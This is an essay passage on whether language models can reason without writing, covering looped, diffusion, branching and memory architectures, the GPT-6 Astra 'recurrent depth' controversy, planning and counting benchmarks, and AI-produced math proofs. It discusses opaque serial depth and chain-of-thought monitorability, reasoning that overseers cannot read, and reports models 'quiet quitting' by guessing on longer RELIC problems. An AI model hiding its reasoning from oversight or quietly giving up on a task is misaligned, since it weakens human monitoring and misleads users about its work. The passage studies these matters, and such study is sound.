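OpenAI has published this score for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. The typical probability that the models assign to the correct token therefore used to rise by about 2% a year, relative to its previous level, and now rises by about 17%.

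This history fits the measurements of unwritten reasoning fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models. Ward and colleagues found that most gains in the same period came from written reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the large jump in what a model could solve without writing came with GPT-6 Astra.

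The scores have weaknesses. They depend on the test text and on how a model splits text into tokens, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with better perplexity do more without a chain of thought. A correlation across successive models can't establish the cause, because developers change many things between one release and the next. GPT-6 Astra is a particularly difficult case. It is reportedly a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once. If so, its jump to 40-minute problems may come partly from a longer chain of computing steps,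 and not just from better pretraining.

### Better use of the same layers

Training can improve what a model does in one pass without changing the number of layers. If a hypothetical 100-layer model spends ten layers on each step of a problem, it can fit ten dependent steps into a pass. If better training lets it do each step in two layers, it can fit 50. A wider network might also do some of the work in parallel, or recall an intermediate result that a narrower one has to calculate. A model can therefore improve a great deal while its number of layers still limits how many dependent steps it can do in one pass.

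Larger networks and better pretraining therefore let language models do more reasoning without writing, so the claim that they can't "regardless of scale" is wrong if scale means those two things. GPT-4's failures, which critics attributed to its fixed number of layers, were partly due to how well it used those layers.

They are still right that the layers set a limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define that limit as the longest path of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as written reasoning, and Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* applies their definition. Better training doesn't lengthen this path. Nobody knows how much of the available depth current models use, so we can't predict from the measured trend when gains from better training will run out.

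## Architectures that loop, revise or branch

A network can take only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes something down. Better training can't raise that limit, but changing the architecture can. Researchers have tried four kinds of change. Looped models run an internal result through the same layers again. Diffusion models fill in a passage over several rounds, in no fixed order. Some models follow several lines of reasoning at once and merge the results, and others rewrite an internal memory as they read. All four add to the computation needed to train or run a model, so a gain means little until the new model has beaten an ordinary one that uses just as much.

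### Thoughts that go back in unwritten

When a model writes an intermediate result, it reduces a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers to one token. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta left out this step in a 2024 model called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Quanta Magazine's *To Make Language Models Work Better, Researchers Sidestep Language* describes how it works:

1. The network reads the question as usual.
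2. It takes the vector that the top layer produces at the last position, but doesn't turn it into a token.
3. It feeds that vector into the bottom layer as the next input.
4. After a set number of these steps, it goes back to writing tokens.

Hao's team used the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. This version has 12 layers, so six unwritten steps add 72 layers of serial depth. The reasoning is still serial, but the model can continue it without writing.

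The team compared Coconut with the same GPT-2 trained to write out its reasoning. On one logic test, both scored 98.8%, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. On another, which involved choosing from a large set of options, Coconut scored 97% and the model that wrote out its reasoning scored 77.5%. On elementary math problems, Coconut scored only 34%, compared with 43% for the other model. Hao suspects Coconut would have done better if it had learned to reason this way from the start.

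A vector can also represent several possibilities at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, studied the task of deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another. In their two-layer transformer, the first unwritten step produces a blend of all the points one link from the start, and each later step extends the blend by one link. The model therefore follows every route at the same time, while a written step has to name one point.

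If no point is more than D links away, D unwritten steps are enough. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes its steps takes about n² tokens for a network of n points. With 1,000 points at most ten links apart, that means ten unwritten steps instead of about a million written tokens. The method still needs memory, because the vector must be large enough to keep the blended points distinguishable. Small models that the researchers trained learned to form such blends without instruction, which suggests that an unwritten step can branch as well as add depth.

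People can't read Coconut's intermediate steps as they can written ones. In training, the model also has to compute its thoughts one after another, whereas an ordinary transformer processes all the written steps of a training example at once.

### Running the same layers again

Jonas Geiping, Tom Goldstein and colleagues (2025) put the loop inside the computation for a single token. Their model has eight layers. A token's vector goes through the first two once, the next four as many times as needed, and the last two once. With 25 passes through the middle four layers, the vector goes through 2 + 25 × 4 + 2 = 104 layers. The model stops looping when further passes hardly change the vector.

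This design, with 3.5 billion parameters, solved about 28% of elementary math problems. OLMo-7B, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters, solved about 4%. Quanta Magazine notes that OLMo had also trained for longer.

The two models in this comparison use different amounts of computing, because looping saves parameters but not computing. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that a looped model should be compared with an ordinary model that takes as much computing to train. For Geiping's model with 32 passes, they estimate that this would be a model with 112 billion parameters. That figure seems about twice too high, since only half of the eight layers loop, but a model half that size would still be far larger than OLMo-7B.

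Gao and colleagues designed their own model, Loopie, with this objection in mind. They halved the number of layers in an ordinary 48-layer network and ran each layer twice, which takes about as much arithmetic but half the memory for intermediate results during training. They used the spare memory to process more text at a time, which made training faster, and used the time saved to train a bigger network, with 27 layers that each run twice. The ordinary model led at first, but Loopie overtook it after about 600 billion tokens of training and stayed ahead until the test ended at 800 billion.

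The two models took the same time to train, but Gao and colleagues estimate that Loopie did about 1.42 times as much arithmetic in that time. Its success therefore shows that looping can make better use of hardware, but not that a looped model learns more from the same amount of arithmetic.

Bai, Qin and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Meituan, made a stricter comparison in *Scaling Looped MoE Language Models under Matched Budgets*. Their models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains many small feed-forward networks but uses only a few of them for any one token. The larger looped model has 20 layers and runs the middle eight twice. Sharing layers saves parameters, which the researchers used for extra experts, so that the looped and ordinary models had the same number of parameters and needed the same amount of computation per token. After training on a trillion tokens,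 the larger looped model scored an average of 1.16 percentage points higher than its ordinary counterpart across four benchmarks. In a second pair of models, which used a different kind of attention, the looped version scored 2.29 points higher. In both pairs, the largest gain was on a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

These gains are modest, and the models had only been pretrained. The test doesn't show whether the gains would persist after reinforcement learning.

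Other results are less favorable. In *CHASE* (2026), looped models predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but worse than ordinary models that used the same amount of computation. They were still competitive on practical tasks, and occasionally ahead. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports that a small looped model beat a 48-layer ordinary model by 5.36 points on a grammar test, with both taking the same amount of computation to run. But training data was scarce, and the ordinary models got worse as they got deeper. The shallowest scored 75.21, less than a point below the looped model's 76.16.

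The successful models add surprisingly little depth, which matters for the question of linear reasoning. Bai and colleagues' larger model and the ordinary model it is compared with both run 28 layers per token. Loopie runs 54 layers, and its comparison model runs 48. The gains must therefore come mostly from better use of parameters and hardware.

Both groups settled on two passes. Bai and colleagues held the total at 20 layer runs and found that going from two passes to seven made predictions slightly worse. With the total fixed, more passes leave fewer distinct layers, so this result shows that too much sharing hurts predictions, not that extra depth is useless. Gao and colleagues found that more passes usually helped a model of a given size, but that two passes gave the most improvement for the extra computation.

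Large models that loop twice roughly double the depth of the looped part, but a network with any fixed number of passes still can't get beyond TC0. To get beyond it, a network would have to loop more on longer inputs. Geiping's model can do this in principle, because its number of passes can vary with the input.

### Writing in any order, and changing what is written

A diffusion language model begins with a row of blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In the usual version, called masked diffusion, each round has three steps:

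1. The model looks at the whole passage, including any tokens to the right of a blank, and predicts a token for every blank at once.
2. It keeps the predictions it is most confident about.
3. It leaves the other positions blank for the next round.

Masked diffusion models don't have to write left to right, but they keep the essential part of the append-only limit because they can't change a token once it is written. In training, an algorithm blanks out random tokens in a real text, and the model learns to restore them. The tokens left visible are always correct, so the model doesn't learn to detect wrong ones. When it generates text, its own predictions become visible tokens, and only the remaining blanks can change.

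Many of these models use "low-confidence remasking", a term that can mislead because it sounds like revision. *SDAR* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as turning only its least confident new guesses back into blanks and leaving tokens from earlier rounds unchanged.

Some variants remove the append-only property because they can revise tokens they have already filled in. If training replaces tokens with random words instead of blanks, any visible token might be wrong, so the model has to learn to correct tokens as well as supply them. Duo, a small model from 2025, works this way. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) keeps the masked model but allows tokens from earlier rounds to become blank again.

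*Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, June 2026) compares eight diffusion models with ordinary language models under the same conditions. The table gives four of the results, with each model at its best setting. GSM8K is a set of elementary math problems.

| Model | How it writes | Sudoku | GSM8K | Computing used on GSM8K (Qwen3-8B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | One token at a time | 8% | 87.4% | 1 |
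| Dream | Masked diffusion over the whole text | 75% | 77.8% | About 1,200 |
| LLaDA | Masked diffusion over the whole text | 46% | 65.4% | About 1,300 |
| Fast-dLLM | Masked diffusion within short blocks | 1% | 83.4% | 1.7 |

Dream can't revise what it has written, so its advantage on Sudoku most plausibly comes from the order in which it fills the grid. Like a person solving a Sudoku, it can fill in the most certain squares first, while a model that writes the grid from left to right has to commit to the top row before it reaches the rest. Fast-dLLM, which also works mostly from left to right, one block at a time, solved almost none of the puzzles.

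Token-by-token models may still be able to solve Sudoku despite this comparison, because they can work through the puzzle in their chain of thought before writing the grid. The small models that Qin and colleagues trained on written searches learned to backtrack on Sudoku. Dream has an easier way to solve a puzzle like this, in which any square can affect any other.

Diffusion decoding also takes a great deal of computation. Every round runs the whole passage through the network again, because a change anywhere can affect every position, so the model can't simply reuse stored keys and values. Fast-dLLM avoids most of this computation by finishing each block before it starts the next, which makes it append-only from block to block.

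Diffusion can save time by filling many blanks in one round, but this reduces serial depth. If a model writes 1,000 tokens in 50 rounds, it makes 50 passes in sequence instead of 1,000. It also chooses each token in a round independently of the others, so it might fill two blanks for a city's name with "Los Francisco", mixing Los Angeles and San Francisco. Bertolani and colleagues varied the number of rounds for texts of 1,024 tokens and found that Dream and LLaDA did badly on mathematics and programming with few rounds and steadily better with more, as one would expect if these problems need sequential steps.

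In a more controlled test, the researchers compared small models trained on the same text. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 20.98, where lower is better. Duo scored 24.36 and an otherwise similar masked model scored 28.45, so the ability to revise didn't make prediction worse. However, both diffusion models used about 150 times as much computing as GPT-2 to write 1,024 tokens.

Cheng and colleagues give a reason why diffusion models also learn more slowly. An ordinary model learns from every token in a training text, while a masked diffusion model learns only from the blanks, which are half of the tokens on average. The researchers therefore train an ordinary model first, then convert it to write in blocks of 4 to 64 tokens, using about 50 billion tokens of further training. Their converted model with 30 billion parameters did better than its ordinary counterpart on tests of scientific reasoning.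 The compromise is promising, but most of the model's training is still ordinary next-token prediction.

### Branches that run side by side

A model that backtracks explores one branch after another in the same text. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a model to explore branches at the same time. The method, APR, works like this:

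1. The main line of reasoning, or parent, reaches a point with several options.
2. It writes a "spawn" instruction with a short description of each option.
3. The software starts a separate line of reasoning, or child, for each description. The children run in parallel, each in its own context window.
4. Each child ends with a "join" instruction and a brief result.
5. The parent receives the results, without the children's working, and continues.

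This resembles the recursive calls that outside software can provide, but here the model learns when to branch and what to report. Pan and colleagues first trained the model on searches written by a program, then used reinforcement learning to reward the parent and children together for correct answers. They compared APR with a model that wrote its whole search in one text, using Countdown, the arithmetic game from the backtracking experiments.

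| What both models had | Search in one text | APR |
|---|---|---|
| A context window of 4,000 tokens | 60.0% | 83.4% |
| 20,000 tokens of writing in total | 66.6% | 80.1% |
| About five seconds per problem | 57.3% | 75.2% |

The first comparison favors APR because each child has its own window, so the whole system can write much more than 4,000 tokens. The second comparison removes that advantage, and APR still leads by 13.5 points. This result is the best evidence here that branching itself is useful, although Countdown suits the method because the game has many independent combinations to try and a program can supply the examples.

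Later systems have applied this approach to larger models and ordinary mathematics, where the gain is mostly in speed. Multiverse (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples of reasoning that splits and merges. The resulting model performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size and generated text up to twice as fast. ThreadWeaver (2025), built on Qwen3-8B, solved 79.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, about as many as comparable models that reason sequentially, with an average speedup of up to 1.53 times. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning to teach Kimi K2.5 (2026) to divide work among up to 100 subagents.

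Branching doesn't help with a problem in which every step depends on the previous one, such as repeated squaring. It also shares the weaknesses of independent attempts and recursive calls, since the children can't use one another's results and the parent receives only their brief reports.

### A memory that changes as the network reads

An ordinary transformer stores keys and values for each token in a cache and never alters them. If a long email exchange puts a meeting on Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday, both days stay in the cache, and the model has to use attention to select the current one. A network with built-in memory can overwrite Tuesday with Thursday.

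In *Titans* (2024), Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni of Google made the memory a small neural network inside the large one. It keeps learning after training has ended. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory M tries to produce the value from the key. The larger its error, the more its weights change:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The squared term in the first line is the error, and ∇ gives the direction of weight change that would increase it fastest. The minus sign reverses that direction. θ sets the size of the change, η carries over some of the previous change, and α sets how quickly old content fades. To look something up later, the model gives the memory a new key and reads the output.

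The researchers combined this memory with attention over a short stretch of recent text. In tests of finding a fact in a long document, Titans worked on inputs of more than two million tokens and was more accurate than the transformers and recurrent models tested alongside it. On a test that requires combining facts scattered through a very long text, Titans did better than GPT-4 despite having a small fraction of its parameters. The Titans models were small, however, and success at finding facts is weak evidence that a model can keep track of everything in a text, which is much harder for current models.

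Larger models use a simpler memory, a table of numbers that the network corrects as it processes text. *Kimi Linear* (2025) uses three layers of this kind for every layer of ordinary attention. Moonshot AI found that this model outperformed a full-attention model given identical training and stored up to 75% less key and value data. Bai and colleagues used the same mechanism in their second looped model.

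With a memory of this kind, the network can revise what it stores, though the text it writes is still append-only. The memory also partly addresses the complaint that a model's parameters stay fixed while it works. But a memory of fixed size can't hold every detail of an arbitrarily long text, so the network has to select which details to keep before it receives the question.

### Why the ordinary transformer has prevailed

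Most of these ideas are older than today's language models. Recurrent networks, which pass an internal state from each word to the next, dominated language processing before the transformer. Transformers replaced them mainly because transformers are much faster to train.

During pretraining, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at the same time, because the text already exists and teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens at each position. In a recurrent network, the state at each token depends on the state at the previous one, so a text of 8,192 tokens requires 8,192 sequential steps and leaves most of a modern chip's parallel circuits idle.

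The need for parallel processing explains which of the new designs have spread. A looped transformer can process every position of a text in parallel on each pass, so looping twice takes two sequential steps rather than thousands. A network that feeds its top-layer result into the next token must process tokens one at a time. Designers can recover some parallelism, as *Titans* does by updating its memory for a group of tokens at a time, but this usually weakens the recurrence.

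In reinforcement learning, the text doesn't exist until the model writes it. The model has to do this one token at a time whatever its design, so a recurrent state adds little delay at that stage. An ordinary transformer is still faster at adjusting its parameters afterward, because it can process all the tokens of the finished answer at once, while a recurrent network has to go through them again in order.

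A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an ordinary transformer needs 20 days of pretraining and two of reinforcement learning, and a recurrent network takes ten times as long to pretrain and 1.5 times as long for reinforcement learning. The transformer takes 22 days in total and the recurrent network 203. If the transformer's reinforcement learning grows to 20 days, the totals are 40 and 230, so using recurrence throughout is still hard to justify. But a developer who pretrains an ordinary transformer and adds the recurrent connection only for reinforcement learning would need 50 days instead of 40. Coconut, which started from an ordinary GPT-2, shows that such an addition is possible, though whether it would work in a large model is an open question.

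*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) describes a network designed from the start with reinforcement learning in mind. One part of the network reads the text in parallel, as a transformer does. The other carries its final internal state from each token to the next, so its serial depth grows with the text. If that part has 20 layers, a state can pass through 20,000 layers of computation over 1,000 tokens without being turned into a written word. This would remove the bottleneck in which only tokens carry information from the top layer back to the bottom. Zhang says that gains in reasoning and efficiency "remain to be established".

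### What laboratories have disclosed

In early September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, another name for looping. According to *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), the technique applies to only part of the network. The report caused alarm because people can't read the reasoning a model does in its loops.

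Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that he didn't deny that the model loops, and that OpenAI referred the newsletter Transformer back to his post when it asked for more information. The Chinese news article *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) explains depth here as the longest chain of steps that can't run in parallel, so a layer that runs twice should count twice.

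Pachocki's figure fits the pattern of the published models, which loop about twice. But OpenAI has never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has, so nobody outside the company can convert the figure into a number of layers. If the figure is right, Astra still has to write down any chain of steps much longer than GPT-4 could manage in one pass. Its jump to 40-minute math problems without written reasoning would then be due more to what each layer does than to the number of layers.

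Astra also writes less when it does reason in text, and some people attributed this to the loops. Sebastian Raschka disagrees in an essay that 机器之心 translated into Chinese as *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. He argues that a better model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. In OpenAI's previous generation, he notes, the model Luna used 80% more tokens than the stronger Sol to reach similar results, and nobody attributed that to hidden reasoning. His explanation is plausible, but only OpenAI could test it, by training the same model with and without the loops.

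Z.ai, a Chinese company, has been more open about its design. It announced on November 23 that its new flagship, GLM-5.4, runs a block of its layers twice. The company says the 750-billion-parameter model is comparable to models with two to three trillion parameters. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, notes that the release included no benchmark scores to support this comparison.

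Anthropic and Google haven't said whether Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 loops. 吕 reports that both companies have discussed similar techniques, but names no source. Hao had told Quanta Magazine that leading companies were unlikely to adopt this kind of reasoning soon because they had invested heavily in their existing designs. Running some of the layers twice may let OpenAI and Z.ai keep most of that investment.

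## How models perform on problems that need planning and revision

If language models could reason only linearly, however large they grew, they should solve small problems but break down on larger ones, and each new generation should break down at about the same problem size as the last. In June 2025, a team at Apple reported a breakdown of this kind.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can grow one step at a time. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. You can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The other three puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, getting actors and their agents across a river, and rearranging stacks of blocks.

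The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. On the smallest puzzles, Claude and DeepSeek did about as well without written reasoning as with it, and sometimes better. On medium-sized puzzles, written reasoning gave them a clear advantage. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks.

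As the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the full algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle.

Critics asked whether the models had simply run out of room. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

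M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written with Anthropic's Claude Opus, estimates that each move takes about ten tokens.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
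| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

Even a model that applies the method perfectly therefore can't list the moves for 15 disks within the limit. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that would print the moves instead. They usually got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Apple's team had marked models wrong for not solving those cases.

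In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Performance still collapsed. An eight-disk solution takes 255 moves and fits easily within the output limit, yet the models typically made their first mistake around move 40. They also mostly failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

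Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models choose to cut long answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an incomplete list, but not a wrong move a sixth of the way through.

Lawsen's programs don't settle the matter, because a model can recall a textbook program without being able to carry out its steps. But the Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of planning. A simple rule gives the next move, so solving it takes no search or backtracking. It mainly measures how long a model can follow a known procedure without a mistake. The failures on the short river puzzle are better evidence of weak planning, though Apple's team suspects that the models had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

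### A million moves without an error

By November 2025, a system built around a language model had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). To have an even chance of making that many moves without an error, a system must average no more than about one error per 1.5 million moves.

The system makes each move in a separate call to the model and has several calls vote. Suppose it keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead. If each call gives the right move with probability p and the same wrong move with probability q = 1 − p, the wrong move wins with probability

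P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + (p/q)ᵏ)

If the model is right 99% of the time and k is 4, the vote has about a one in 96 million chance of getting a step wrong, which leaves a 1% chance of any error in the whole run. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote raises its chance of error from 60% to 84%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave four models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the method for each puzzle but no tools. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time on any one move, so voting works well. In the checkers puzzle, it got most moves right almost every time but a few wrong more than half the time. The difficult moves differed from model to model, which suggests that the difficulty comes from each model's training and not from the transformer design they share.

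Models were generally more reliable when they made each move in a fresh context than when they wrote the whole solution in one text. This supports Newman's claim that a growing transcript puts a model at a disadvantage. GPT-5.2 was an exception on the larger checkers puzzles, where it did better when it made several moves in a row. After one correct move, it tended to keep making correct moves, so its earlier text helped it.

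Pushkin and Abbé address this by having the model look ahead when the votes on a move disagree. The model predicts eight moves at a time from both the current position and the previous one, and the system takes a vote among those predictions. Since a bad move soon causes trouble, looking ahead gives the model a chance to notice and correct it. o4-mini's success rate rose from zero to 76% on puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, which take 195 moves. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 on each side, which take 323 moves. In Apple's study, the models' accuracy had collapsed at four on each side, or 24 moves.

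### Newer models on their own

Some newer models plan well without a voting system. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro a shuffled list of facts about towers of blocks, such as which block sits on which. The model had to dig out certain blocks and stack them in a given order. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. Two conventional planning programs failed at about 25 target blocks, although at least one of them had only 60 seconds per problem.

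This task has the same structure as the star-shaped maps on which small transformers could only guess the first step. The table is the central station, each tower is a line, and the model has to work out which tower holds the block it needs. Gemini, which reasoned in writing first, made that choice correctly more than 100 times in one plan. It could still do this when the researchers disguised the task as an abstract puzzle about graphs, though it began to fail at around 90 target blocks and failed consistently after 150.

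However, Gemini wasn't reliable. Across all sizes, up to 220 target blocks, it solved about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for only 21%. These results are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of its plans as almost perfectly optimal. When each tower held two target blocks, and Gemini could therefore no longer treat the towers separately, it solved just as many problems but found the shortest plan for only 10%. The plans that worked were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

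In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles and found that they collapsed abruptly, but at different points. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed there but solved logic problems through level six, while most of the others failed by level three. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. The study counts answers that its software can't read as collapses, so it may exaggerate how suddenly the models fail. Even so, a limit set by the transformer design alone should not vary this much from one transformer to another.

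### Judging strings against a grammar

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models put in more effort as problems get harder. It gave each model an invented grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could produce the string.

In a tiny grammar of this kind, a sentence is a P followed by a Q, a P is either "ka" or a P followed by "lo", and a Q is "mi". This grammar can produce "ka lo lo mi" but not "lo ka mi". The grammars in the test could have hundreds of rules, and many rules may apply to the same symbols. A solver therefore has to try a way of dividing the string, see whether each part works, and go back if it doesn't. With standard methods, the work grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string of 50 symbols takes about 125 times as much work as a string of 10.

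| Model | Accuracy (guessing = 50%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% |

Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, and all fell to about chance with the largest grammars. Their reasoning peaked at about 10% of the available tokens and then got shorter as the strings got longer, even though the task required more of it.

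Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the visible reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often applied the rules. On longer ones, they switched to guessing from irrelevant features, such as the string's length, which Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting". OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same pattern.

Longer problems of this kind need a longer chain of thought, so a model that stops extending its reasoning will fail. These models had learned to stop too early, with 90% of their allowance unused. Their architecture didn't force them to stop there, and training can change when they stop.

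The paper came out in July 2026, but it tested OpenAI's models in April and May 2025, so those results may already be out of date. In more recent tests by Tomlinson and colleagues, GPT-5.2's reasoning grew in step with the input and its answers stayed nearly perfect, though the problems were simpler.

Petty and colleagues also fine-tuned the two Gemma models on grammars, strings and correct answers without intermediate steps, but this made no significant difference to their performance. The result fits the Countdown experiments, in which models learned to search from text that showed the steps of a search.

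### Counting to the limit

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 126 model variants on an even simpler procedure. They gave each one a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asked for the number of items, with tools turned off. The test began with lists of about 32 items and moved to longer ones while the model's average error stayed below 5%.

Every model counted accurately up to a limit, which was far below the length of its context window. Newer models often had higher limits. Beyond their limits, the models gave round numbers that could be very wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, jumped to answers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000. In a harder version, the models counted only the records in which one symbol matched the most deeply nested symbol in a set of brackets. The best model stayed reliable up to 416 matches.

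Dai and Fan examined the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, which made its first counting error at 27 items. Before that point, the activations changed linearly with the count along one direction. This pattern disappeared where the answers went wrong. They conclude that models count by using up a limited supply of internal states, like a child counting on fingers, rather than by applying a general rule.

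They also argue that more reasoning can't fix this, because reasoning versions of the same models used several times as many tokens for little or no gain. That conclusion goes too far, because a list of identical letters has nothing to mark the model's place, so a model counting in writing can't easily tell which "a" comes next. Kraus and colleagues found that models handled long lists better when each item had a numbered label, and the counting test deliberately leaves out any such aid.

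Dai and Fan found only weak to moderate correlations between models' counting limits and their scores on tests of science and programming. A model can therefore be poor at long, dull procedures and still be good at hard problems. Much more striking examples came from mathematics in the second half of 2026.

### The mathematics of late 2026

Unlike puzzles with a known method, open problems in mathematics can show whether a model can find a new method. Nobody knows in advance which approach will work, most attempts fail, and one gap that can't be repaired invalidates a proof.

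On October 6, OpenAI published 372 results that an unreleased model had produced on open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%, so it fully solved about 6% of all the problems it tried. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, had verified 42% of the proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

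OpenAI said that almost all the results came from one agent working from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The average result took three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at one to 20 million tokens. If that estimate is right, many of these runs must have exceeded a million-token context window, and the software must have carried information from one window to the next.

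OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, along with summaries of the model's attempts instead of its full reasoning, so outsiders can't count how often the model changed its approach.

An internal version of GPT-6 Astra produced an earlier set of ten results, and people had a larger part in presenting them. According to OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of the company's previous model. People then used Astra to turn the arguments into manuscripts.

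On October 18, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. OpenAI published it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), with a Lean version finished the day after the discovery. The translation into Lean was so quick that the argument was probably close to correct before the computer checked it. If so, the models must have found and fixed most of their mistakes themselves.

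The Riemann hypothesis took months and more human guidance, although Levent Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that he released the proof on November 20 as code, not as a research paper. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long.

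The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it the next day. At even ten tokens per line, that is 170 million tokens, far more than any model's context window can hold, so Claude and Alpöge must have built the proof in pieces and kept them in files. The proof didn't have to be so long, since *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines.

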